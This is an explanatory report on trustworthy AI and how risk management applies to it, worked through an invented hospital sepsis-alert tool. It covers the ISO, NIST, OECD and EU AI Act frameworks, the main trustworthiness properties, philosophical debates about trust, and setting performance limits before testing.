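# Trustworthy AI: its components and how risk management must be adapted

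## What risk management is and why AI strains it

Trustworthy AI usually means AI systems that people have good grounds to rely on. Those grounds include reliability, security and fairness. They also include evidence of risk management, which means working out how the system could hurt people and doing something about it. Makers of medical devices and machinery practised risk management long before machine learning, and much current AI guidance adapts their methods.

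In this report, an AI system is a whole product or service, made up of the input data, the screen staff see, the safeguards, and the model. The model is the part that has been trained on data and turns inputs into outputs. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

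In a hypothetical example, a company sells a hospital a tool that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The company is called the provider and the hospital is called the deployer.

### From hazard to harm

Harm is injury or damage to people, their rights, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people or things to a hazard.

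In the invented hospital, a missing alert is a hazard. It doesn't cause harm by itself, since the doctor may already have started antibiotics. A hazardous situation arises when a patient with sepsis is on a ward where the staff assume that no alert means the patient is fine. Harm occurs if treatment starts too late and the patient's kidneys fail. The sequence can stop at any step, since a nurse may notice the fever or the patient may recover despite the delay.

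In product safety, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A risk control is a measure that lowers either one. For example, the hospital could have nurses check every patient at fixed hours, whatever the tool shows. This would interrupt the chain of events leading to harm without changing the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

Harm can also occur when the model is right. If the tool raises many false alarms, tired staff may stop responding, even to correct alerts. Examining only the model's errors would miss this, so risk management covers the whole AI system.

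### The loop of ISO 14971

The established risk management process for medical devices comes from ISO 14971, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2019. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) outlines the process in the final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to applying the standard to devices that use machine learning.

The manufacturer begins with risk analysis. It documents the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, lists the characteristics that affect safety, identifies hazards and hazardous situations, and estimates the risk from each. It then evaluates the risks by comparing each estimate with criteria, set beforehand, for which risks are acceptable. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer moves to risk control, where it chooses measures, implements them, checks that they work, and evaluates the remaining risk.

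The manufacturer then judges the overall residual risk, which combines all the risks that remain. This is a separate step because many small risks, each tolerable alone, can add up to more harm than the device's benefits justify. The manufacturer must also tell users about significant residual risks. After a final review, the device goes into production, and the manufacturer keeps collecting, reviewing and acting on information from the field. The process is a loop because the manufacturer returns to the analysis when someone reports an unforeseen hazard.

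In one cycle of risk management for the invented sepsis tool, the provider might identify false reassurance as a route to harm and estimate that the risk is above the limit. The provider then makes the fixed-hour nursing checks a condition of use, which brings the estimate below the limit. A year later, the hospital reports that busy wards skip the checks. The control no longer works as assumed, so the provider has to estimate the risk again.

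Top management must supply resources and competent staff and set the policy that guides the rules on acceptable risk. For devices that use machine learning, ISO asks for a broad team that includes people trained in model development, information technology, software validation and usability, and people who know the clinical workflow. Someone on the team should know what the data "actually mean in clinical practice". A data scientist may not know, for instance, that a missing blood test often means a doctor saw no reason to order one.

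### Two meanings of the word "risk"

AI standards also define risk differently from ISO 14971, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. In ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management for organisations, and ISO/IEC 23894, the corresponding guidance for AI, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO contrasts the two definitions and describes the second as useful for organisational or business risk management.

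ISO 14971 aims to protect patients, users and other people, as well as property and the environment, whereas ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of the objectives of the organisation that manages it. If the provider of the invented sepsis tool adds a contract clause that makes the hospital liable for missed cases, the provider's finances become more certain, so its risk under ISO 31000 falls. The risk under ISO 14971 stays the same because just as many patients go untreated. An organisation can include patient safety among its objectives, which brings the two assessments closer, but ISO 31000 leaves that choice to the organisation.

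The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a definition of risk that falls somewhere between the previous two. Its definition combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which may be good or bad, and counts harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as to organisations. NIST sets no level of tolerable risk. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, which is awkward when the person bearing the risk is a patient in a hospital run by another organisation.

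CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard (prEN 18228), follows the product-safety approach to risk. It defines risk with the same two components as ISO 14971, and its process covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Its scope clause excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". Whether a patient can rely on the sepsis tool is a question about risk in this product-safety sense.

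### How a model learns, and how to count its errors

A model contains numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. For the invented tool, these are past patient records, each labeled with whether the patient developed sepsis. The algorithm finds whatever combination of measurements best reproduces those labels, without anyone writing a rule such as "alert when the heart rate passes 110".

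The developers then run the trained model on test data, which ISO defines as sharing no records with the training data. This separation helps them detect overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training examples too closely, including accidental patterns and noise, and then fails on new patients. A large gap between the training and test errors indicates overfitting.

Suppose the hospital admits 10,000 patients, 5% of whom develop sepsis. All figures for this tool are invented.

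| | Patient has sepsis | Patient does not have sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alerts | 400 caught | 950 false alarms | 1,350 |
| Tool stays silent | 100 missed | 8,550 correct silences | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%.

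Newcomers often find that last figure surprising, because 80% and 90% sound like the marks of a fairly accurate tool. But patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 19 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is more than four fifths of a small one. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Here that gives 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), again about 30%.

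The tool's reliability looks different to nurses and patients. A nurse who answers alerts finds that seven in ten are false, while a patient with sepsis has a one in five chance of being missed. When the tool gives no alert, it is correct for 8,550 of 8,650 patients, nearly 99%, so staff have good reason to trust it, and that trust leads to the hazardous situation described earlier.

These numbers alone do not measure risk, because a missed case only makes harm possible. To estimate the risk from the 100 missed cases, the provider has to find out how many of those patients the staff would catch anyway and what happens to the rest.

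### Three assumptions that AI weakens

The ISO 14971 loop works best for products that engineers design part by part. For these products, it is roughly true that someone can specify correct behaviour in advance, that engineers can trace a failure to a faulty part, and that the product in use is the same one the assessors examined. Machine learning weakens all three assumptions. Appendix B of NIST's framework lists fourteen AI risks that are new or greater compared with traditional software, and most of them relate to one of these assumptions.

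**Specifying correct behaviour.** An infusion pump set to five millilitres an hour should deliver that amount, and a tester can measure whether it does. The provider of the sepsis tool can require it to catch 80% of cases but cannot specify which 80%, or the right output for every possible patient. If it could, it would not need a trained model. NIST's list begins with the problems that the data may misrepresent the setting where people will use the system, and that the "ground truth", the correct answer to compare outputs with, may be missing or may not exist. Two doctors reading the same chart can disagree about whether a patient had sepsis and when it began. When they do, the 80% figure measures agreement with one set of labels. Other entries on the list follow from these problems: testing standards are underdeveloped, testers have trouble deciding what to test, and developers cannot predict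 or detect side effects beyond what statistical measures pick up.

Medicine already knows how to regulate products that are right only some of the time. Laboratory tests have limited sensitivity and specificity, and drug makers cannot say in advance which patients will respond. The new difficulty with a trained model is that people may know very little about the basis of its outputs. A blood test typically measures a known substance with a known link to the disease. The sepsis model can use any regularity in the records, including the habits of the doctors who ordered the tests, and those habits differ between hospitals. Good performance at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another.

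An AI system's failure can be hard to trace to a single part. If a pump delivers too much, an engineer can open it and perhaps find a worn valve. When the sepsis tool misses a patient, every component may have worked as designed, because the output came from all the parameters together. NIST notes that many systems contain billions or even trillions of decision points. It also lists greater opacity, doubts about reproducibility, and difficulty predicting how large pre-trained models will fail. ISO refers to the "black-box problem" and notes that even well-trained clinicians can struggle to understand how a device reached its output.

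Some failures have an ordinary cause, such as a laboratory that starts reporting results in different units, and some models are simple enough to understand by inspection. Where there is no such cause, repair is the harder problem. An engineer can replace a pump's valve without altering the rest of the pump, but fixing a model often requires further training, which shifts parameters that many other outputs depend on. NIST warns that changes during training, intentional or not, can fundamentally alter performance, so an update that catches patients the old version missed may miss others whom the old version caught.

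Risks can also be hard to trace across companies. A provider that builds on someone else's pre-trained model may know little about the data used to train it. NIST notes that a system's developer and its operator may measure risk differently, and that the developer may not disclose its methods.

**Staying the same product.** Suppose no parameter of the invented tool changes, but the hospital begins to admit many more patients for planned surgery, and the share with sepsis falls from 5% to 2%. Among 10,000 admissions, 200 patients now have sepsis. The tool catches 160 of them and raises 980 false alarms, so only about 14% of alerts are right, down from 30%. The real figure could be lower, because this calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same with a different mix of patients.

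Such changes in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them are called drift. Two entries on NIST's list concern drift. Data sets become outdated relative to the setting of use, and AI systems may need more frequent maintenance as a result. Maintenance also changes the product. ISO distinguishes planned retraining on collected patient data from continuous learning, in which the model updates with each new patient's data. Planned retraining produces a new version that can be tested before release, whereas in continuous learning the first update replaces the exact model that the assessors examined.

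A few of the fourteen entries fall outside this scheme, including the privacy risk from pooling large amounts of data and the environmental impact of computing. The list, published in January 2023, is expert judgement gathered through workshops and public comment. NIST does not measure how much each item adds to the risk, and it compares AI with conventional software, which had its own problems with specification and tracing. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist of risks to examine than as evidence that the existing risk management process fails.

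### The main documents and where they stand

ISO's technical committee for medical devices concluded that the existing risk management process could stay in place. ISO (2026) published the first edition of ISO/TS 24971-2 in June 2026. The final draft states that the specification provides no new risk management process and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. It offers guidance on topics including data management, unwanted bias and retraining, but excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. On this view, AI changes which hazards to look for and what evidence to accept at each step, but the order of the steps stays the same.

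In the United States, the main general document is the NIST framework, which is voluntary and covers every sector. It sets out the characteristics of trustworthy AI and organizes the work under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and runs through the other three. "Map" establishes the context: the system's purpose, its users, the people it affects and what could go wrong. It also includes a first decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers analyzing and tracking the risks found, and "manage" covers prioritizing and responding to them. These functions correspond loosely to ISO 14971. Mapping resembles the early part of risk analysis, for example, but NIST lets users take the functions in any order once governance is in place and says that the actions under them are not a checklist.

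According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page, the agency is revising the framework, and the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Some US federal documents now use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI, regardless of how capable the system is. According to the page for NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed the agency to use the term, and the page now has "SI" in most places where one would expect "AI". OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, applies the term to the tools that banks use for credit decisions and fraud detection.

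In the European Union, risk management for some AI systems will be a legal duty. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest product requirements, including a risk management system, on "high-risk" systems. In many cases, providers were due to comply from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the dates. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to a sepsis tool like the invented one, as a medical device.

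The delay was largely due to late technical standards. The European Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to deliver them by August 2025, but they could not. Standards under the Act are voluntary, but the Commission considers them decisive for legal certainty because they show companies what to do and authorities what to check. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, went to national standards bodies for enquiry in May 2026, with a warning on its cover that the text may change without notice. The draft would require every provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels. The Commission also has to write guidelines on the Act's provisions for risk management and quality management systems, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), a July overview from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

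## The properties that make an AI system trustworthy

A sepsis tool that catches 80% of cases could still leak patient records, work badly for one group of patients, or leave nurses unable to tell why it raised an alert. A provider that looks only for missed cases will overlook these problems. Expert groups and public bodies have therefore drawn up lists of trustworthiness properties, the qualities that give people grounds to rely on a system. Three of the most influential come from an expert group that advised the European Commission, from NIST, and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

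### How the three lists came about

In *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. Each of these three components is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a medical tool can comply with every law and still treat patients badly, and a well-intentioned one can hurt them if it malfunctions. The lawyer Hughes-Jennett notes in *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the guidance concentrates on the ethical and robust components.

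The group derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out what a system does and why. It then turned the principles into seven requirements. Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a library's summary of the document, lists them as human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. One principle can support several requirements, as prevention of harm does for robustness and privacy. The group linked accountability to fairness because fair treatment includes the chance to contest a decision and obtain redress.

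The guidelines end with an assessment list of questions. The list is mainly for developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The Commission began piloting it in summer 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020. Neither the guidelines nor the list is binding. The preamble to the AI Act recalls the seven requirements as non-binding principles, and the legal duties are in the Act's articles.

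NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's framework, sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems. Four of them pair two qualities: validity with reliability, security with resilience, transparency with accountability, and explainability with interpretability. The other three are safety, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" forms the base because NIST considers it necessary for trustworthiness. If the sepsis tool can't predict sepsis, strong encryption and clear explanations won't make it worth relying on. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. Outsiders have trouble judging whether a system is fair or secure if they know nothing about it.

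NIST took several definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness terms, and did not derive its list from rights. It describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but also says that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. To reconcile these statements, someone must first decide which characteristics matter for a given use. Privacy, for example, matters a great deal for a tool that reads patient records but very little for one that reads pump vibrations. NIST leaves that decision and the choice of metrics and thresholds to the people involved.

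The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its principles in 2019 and revised them on 3 May 2024, partly because of generative AI. Digital Watch's *OECD updates its AI Principles* counts 47 adherents, including the EU. There are five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which covers fairness and privacy
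- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Under the 2024 text of the OECD principles, there should be ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm, and those who build and run AI should address misinformation that it amplifies. The OECD list includes both properties of a single system, such as robustness, which a tester can check in the sepsis tool, and goals for AI across a whole society, such as inclusive growth.

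NIST, the OECD and the EU at least define an AI system in much the same way. NIST adapted its definition from the OECD's 2019 text. The OECD updated that text in November 2023, and EU legislators adopted the new version in the AI Act, according to *OECD updates AI principles*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

| Property | EU expert group (2019) | NIST (2023) | OECD (revised 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
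| Validity and reliability | Part of technical robustness and safety | Separate entry, the base for the rest | No separate entry; closest to robustness |
| Safety | Merged with robustness | Separate entry | Merged with robustness and security |
| Security and resilience | Part of technical robustness and safety | Separate entry | Security merged with robustness and safety |
| Human oversight | Separate entry, with human agency | No entry; human intervention is a means to safety | Part of the human rights principle |
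| Transparency | Separate entry | Merged with accountability | Merged with explainability |
| Explainability | Part of transparency | Separate entry, with interpretability | Merged with transparency |
| Accountability | Separate entry | Merged with transparency | Separate entry |
| Privacy | Separate entry, with data governance | Separate entry | Part of the human rights principle |
| Fairness | Separate entry, with non-discrimination | Separate entry | Part of the human rights principle |
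| Benefit to society and the environment | Separate entry | No entry; "safe" covers danger to the environment | Separate entry |
| Lawfulness | One of the three components | No entry | Part of the human rights principle, as the rule of law |

The EU group and NIST differ mostly in how they group the properties, but a more substantial difference is why they value human oversight. The EU group based oversight on respect for human autonomy, so a doctor's power to overrule the sepsis tool has value even if the tool is right more often than the doctor. NIST's chapter mentions human intervention mainly as a way to catch errors and stop a system that misbehaves. On that reasoning, the case for oversight weakens if doctors overrule correct alerts more often than wrong ones.

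### Valid, reliable and robust

Of the three bodies, NIST gives the most exact definitions. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

A system can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the provider of the hypothetical sepsis tool trained it to predict which patients' final bills would list sepsis, and it does this well every month. The hospital wants a warning hours before a patient gets worse, but some of the data that best predict the bill appear only after a doctor has started treatment. The tool does what its developers specified, but nobody has shown that it works for the hospital's purpose.

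NIST defines accuracy as how close results are to the true values, or to values that people accept as true. Doctors' diagnoses of sepsis are an example of accepted values, and they can conflict.

People often confuse reliability, which concerns performance under stated conditions, with robustness, which is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. The invented tool might have a specificity of 90% on the general wards every month but only 60% on the maternity ward, because pregnancy normally raises the pulse and the white blood cell count, and the model treats both as signs of infection. It would be reliable on the general wards but not robust. A tool that catches half of all cases in every hospital in the country is robust by this definition, but it isn't reliable if the hospitals require it to catch 80%.

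NIST goes beyond the definition of robustness by saying that a robust system should also limit potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. For example, if staff use an adult sepsis tool for a child, a message that the tool does not cover children is safer than no message, which staff might take as a sign that the child does not have sepsis.

### Safe, secure and resilient

NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. This definition leaves out rights, so a program that ranks job applicants can count as safe even if it unfairly rejects older people.

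The definition is also very strict if read literally. The hypothetical sepsis tool misses 100 patients in 10,000 admissions, and some of them may come to harm because staff relied on the absence of an alert. ISO 14971 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a device can be safe even if it sometimes contributes to an injury. Medicine could hardly use the word "safe" in any other way, but the ISO definition leaves open who decides which risks are acceptable.

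A secure system has mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use, which keep its data confidential, protect the system's integrity against tampering, and keep it available to authorised users. NIST lists three common security concerns for AI. Attackers may craft inputs that make a model err (adversarial examples), tamper with its training data (data poisoning), or steal the model or its training data through the interface that serves its outputs.

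Resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events or changes and, if necessary, to "degrade safely and gracefully". These events include ordinary failures as well as attacks. If the hospital's laboratory system crashes, a resilient sepsis tool displays a warning on the wards that it has no blood results, so that nurses go back to checking patients by hand, and it resumes normal work when the results return. The same tool could still be insecure if everyone on the ward shares a password and anyone who learns it can copy the records. A tool with excellent protection against intruders could lack resilience if its screen goes blank when the blood results stop, because staff may take a blank screen to mean that no patient is in danger.

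NIST says that security includes resilience as well as protocols for avoiding, protecting against, responding to and recovering from attacks. This is slightly confusing because NIST's definition of resilience also covers events without an attacker. It is easier to treat the two as overlapping. Recovery from an attack belongs to both, while a laboratory crash concerns only resilience.

### Transparent, explainable and interpretable

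Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This includes information about the training data, the design decisions, the intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system and when. Explainability concerns how a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means, given the system's purpose. NIST summarises the three as the answers to "what happened", "how" and "why", respectively.

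Suppose the hypothetical tool raises an alert. If the tool is transparent, the hospital can look up which version of the model was running, which readings it received and who set the alert threshold. If it is explainable, an engineer can describe how the model combined those readings into a score above the threshold. If it is interpretable, the nurse can learn that the patient's blood pressure is falling in a way that often comes before sepsis, and that a doctor should examine the patient soon.

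A system can have some of these properties without the others. A provider may be very transparent and publish every parameter of a large model, but nobody can say how those parameters produce a given alert. An engineer may explain the mechanism correctly in terms that mean nothing to a nurse. A provider that discloses nothing about its training data may still give the nurse a clear reason for each alert.

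Many machine learning researchers use the words "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, calls a model "interpretable" only if people can understand it directly, and "explainable" if it is opaque and comes with a separate explanation produced afterward. Rudin warns that this explanation can misrepresent what the model computes. A hospital that buys an "explainable" tool should therefore ask which meaning the seller intends.

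NIST bases its case for explanations on the assumption that people perceive a risk when they can't make sense of a system's output. But an explanation might reassure staff without improving the alerts, and if the alerts are poor, the reassurance could do harm. NIST also claims that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit, which is a stronger reason to want them.

NIST pairs transparency with accountability but does not define accountability in one sentence, saying only that it presupposes transparency. The EU group was more specific and required mechanisms that ensure responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes. Transparency alone does not ensure this responsibility. The provider of the sepsis tool could publish every missed case, yet its contract with the hospital could leave nobody with a duty to investigate the cases or compensate the patients.

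### Privacy-enhanced and fair

NIST describes privacy as the norms and practices that help safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity. They include freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's control over information about themselves. A system can be secure but not private, as when a hospital guards its records perfectly but uses them for a purpose that patients never agreed to. An AI model may also infer private facts that nobody recorded, such as a pregnancy, and securing the database does not address this risk.

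A "privacy-enhanced" system uses techniques such as removing identifying details or reporting only aggregate results. These techniques can make it less accurate. If the provider of the sepsis tool deletes rare diagnoses because they could identify patients, the model may perform worse for people with those conditions. NIST notes that where data are sparse, such a loss of accuracy can affect fairness.

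NIST's concept of fairness includes equality and equity and addresses harmful bias and discrimination. NIST does not set a single standard, because perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and applications. It distinguishes three categories of bias, all of which can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions and society. For example, a hospital may have ordered fewer tests for patients who speak little English, so their records contain less information. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, such as training data that includes few of these patients. Human-cognitive bias affects how people use an AI system's output, as when a nurse dismisses an alert because the patient can't describe any symptoms.

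NIST gives "highly secure but unfair" systems as one example of an undesirable combination. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 500 sepsis patients speak little English, and that the tool catches 50 of them and 350 of the other 400. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, and its security has never been breached, but it misses half of the patients who speak little English and only an eighth of the others.

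Removing that gap would not necessarily make the system fair. NIST points out that predictions can be roughly balanced between demographic groups while people with disabilities still can't use the system. Improving one property can also weaken another. NIST says that analysis can reveal such conflicts but not how to resolve them, because that depends on the values at stake.

### The revision of NIST's framework

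NIST's definitions may change because the July 2025 AI Action Plan orders the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025), the plan treats ideological bias as an obstacle to AI progress and says AI systems must protect free speech and American values.

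As of early December 2026, NIST had not published a revised text, and its website still offered the 2023 version. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that builds on the framework and covers trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will guide operators towards specific risk management practices.

The order would have little direct effect on most of the seven definitions. The chapter on trustworthiness mentions neither misinformation nor climate change. The definition of fairness is the most likely to change because it refers to equity and systemic bias. An edit could remove as little as one word, or it could remove the discussion of systemic bias and leave only statistical bias. The broader edit would make it easier to overlook the missing tests in the hospital example. The order also conflicts with the OECD's revision of its principles, which had expanded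 them about fifteen months earlier to address misinformation. The United States was among the adherents.

The AI Risk Management Framework has kept its name despite the federal switch to the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under that name. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Dickey explains that agencies do not have to rewrite existing documents.

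### Trust or reliance

Some critics object to the word "trustworthy" itself. Philosophers often separate trust from reliance. If a shelf you rely on to hold your books collapses, you will be annoyed, but you won't feel betrayed the way you would if a friend you trusted broke a promise.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this distinction to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan considers three accounts of trust. On the affective account, the trusted party acts from goodwill towards the person who trusts it, which AI cannot do because it has no emotions. On the normative account, the trusted party is responsible if it fails to do what it ought to do, but nobody can hold a model responsible. On the rational account, trust is a calculated prediction of how the other party will behave. People can make such predictions about AI, but Ryan argues that this is only reliance.

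Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy is harmful as well as inaccurate, because it encourages people to treat AI as a person and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. If the sepsis tool misses a patient, for example, the provider and the hospital could both deflect responsibility by saying that the tool let them down.

The EU group's guidelines offer a partial answer to this, because they apply trustworthiness to the people and processes around an AI system as well as to its technology, and people can have goodwill and bear responsibility. But if the people are the ones who deserve trust, Ryan's critics still have to explain why the AI should be called trustworthy.

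*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg, 2021) defines trust in AI without requiring goodwill or moral responsibility. The user must stand to lose something if the model fails, and must expect the model to keep to a "contract", an explicit or implicit commitment about its behaviour. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted when this capability causes it.

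The causal condition rules out trust that is correct only by luck. Suppose the hospital secretly replaced the sepsis tool with a much worse version, and the nurses still relied on it as much as before, even after they had time to see the results. Their trust evidently did not depend on how well the tool worked, so it was unwarranted even before the switch. Warranted trust can come from seeing that the model reasons in a way the user finds sound, or from evidence of its behaviour, such as test results and a record of past use.

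Ryan could accept all of this and still call it reliance, so the disagreement is partly about words. For risk management, the account by Jacovi and colleagues is more useful because it requires a statement of what the system is supposed to do. Calling a system "trustworthy" then means little without specifying the task and the people it serves. But a contract can set too low a standard. If a provider promises that its tool will catch 10% of sepsis cases, and it does, the tool is trustworthy by this definition, so someone still has to judge whether the promise is good enough.

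### Who decides what is good enough

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU has confused this judgement with trustworthiness, and that the AI Act treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in public institutions and AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU relies on a simplistic idea of trust. They doubt that the Act can create public trust as intended, and warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

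A medical AI tool can have an acceptable average risk, and so be allowed on the market, without being trustworthy for every patient. In the invented hospital, a regulator may accept the sepsis tool because it prevents many deaths overall. But a patient who speaks little English has a one in two chance of being missed, and so has little reason to rely on it.

In the Act's defence, providers of high-risk systems must do more than keep risk acceptable. They also have duties on data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which cover much of the expert group's list. Legislators cannot order people to trust a product, and making companies produce evidence may be the most they can do. Still, Laux and colleagues have a point about who judges that evidence. The draft European standard on risk management leaves providers to set their own criteria for acceptable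 risk, and the patients who bear the risk may have no say.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the EU expert group's 52 members, criticized the guidelines more harshly in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), published the day they came out. "Ethics washing" means using ethical language to look responsible and to put off binding rules. Metzinger complained that industry dominated the group, which had only four ethicists. He also objected that the final text had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which were uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. Even so, he considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

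Later events partly refuted the charge. The guidelines did not prevent regulation. The EU passed a binding law that draws on their vocabulary and has banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025, although it does not cover military AI. But the Act's main duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, more than eight years after the expert group published its list.

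## Measuring the properties and setting limits before testing

A provider can't test a sepsis tool for reliability or fairness directly, so it has to choose something to count, such as the share of sepsis cases the tool catches, and decide what result would be good enough. It matters a great deal whether the provider makes these choices before or after seeing the results.

### Fixing the limit first

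A performance acceptance criterion is a limit, fixed before testing, that the model's measured performance must meet. The provider of the invented sepsis tool might require a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 90% at hospitals that supplied no training data. ISO advises manufacturers to set these criteria during concept development, before they train the model, because otherwise the test results could influence the limits.

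This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the provider has spent two years on the tool and sets no limit before the test, which shows a sensitivity of 76%. Someone then points out that the figure rises to 81% if they leave out patients who were already very ill when they arrived. That may be a reasonable argument, but nobody would have looked for it if the first result had been 84%. If the provider can always find a reason to accept the result, the test is little evidence that the tool is good.

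Before testing, the provider should set the alert threshold or limits on both error rates, because otherwise it could raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. It should also decide in advance which patients to include, what counts as sepsis, and how early an alert must come. NIST adds that the test data should represent the conditions of expected use. If the provider later finds a good reason to change a limit, it can record the reason and test the tool again on new data.

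ISO distinguishes these limits from risk acceptability criteria, which are rules for deciding which risks may remain. The tool could reach 80% sensitivity and still pose an unacceptable risk if staff rely on the absence of an alert and treat the 100 missed patients too late. A tool with 75% sensitivity would fail the performance test, but the risk from missed cases might be acceptable on a ward where nurses examine every patient every few hours. Ideally, the provider first decides what risk is acceptable and then sets the sensitivity needed to achieve it. If it picks 80% because a competitor's tool achieves that, passing the test is only weak evidence that patients are safe.

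Each property also needs its own limit, because an average can hide a failure. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), a comparison of small language models, the older model Gemma-1.1-7B scores 64% overall, the average of 82% for ethics, 69% for robustness, 60% for privacy and 45% for fairness. In one pruned version, with some parameters removed to save computing power, the overall score was only 6 points lower, but fairness was 15 points lower, at 30%. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*, propose reporting a profile of eight dimensions, with overrides that stop a good average from masking a critical safety failure.

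### Accuracy and calibration

Sensitivity and specificity describe a tool at one alert threshold. To compare models across all thresholds, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC). For the sepsis tool, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is a perfect ranking.

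A model can rank patients well and still give misleading probabilities. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If the sepsis tool displays "80% risk" with every alert, but only 30% of those patients have sepsis, it is badly calibrated, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. A tool that gives every patient a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated in the invented hospital, where 5% develop sepsis, but useless because it can't tell patients apart. To check calibration, testers group patients with similar predicted risks and compare each group's average prediction with the share who developed sepsis.

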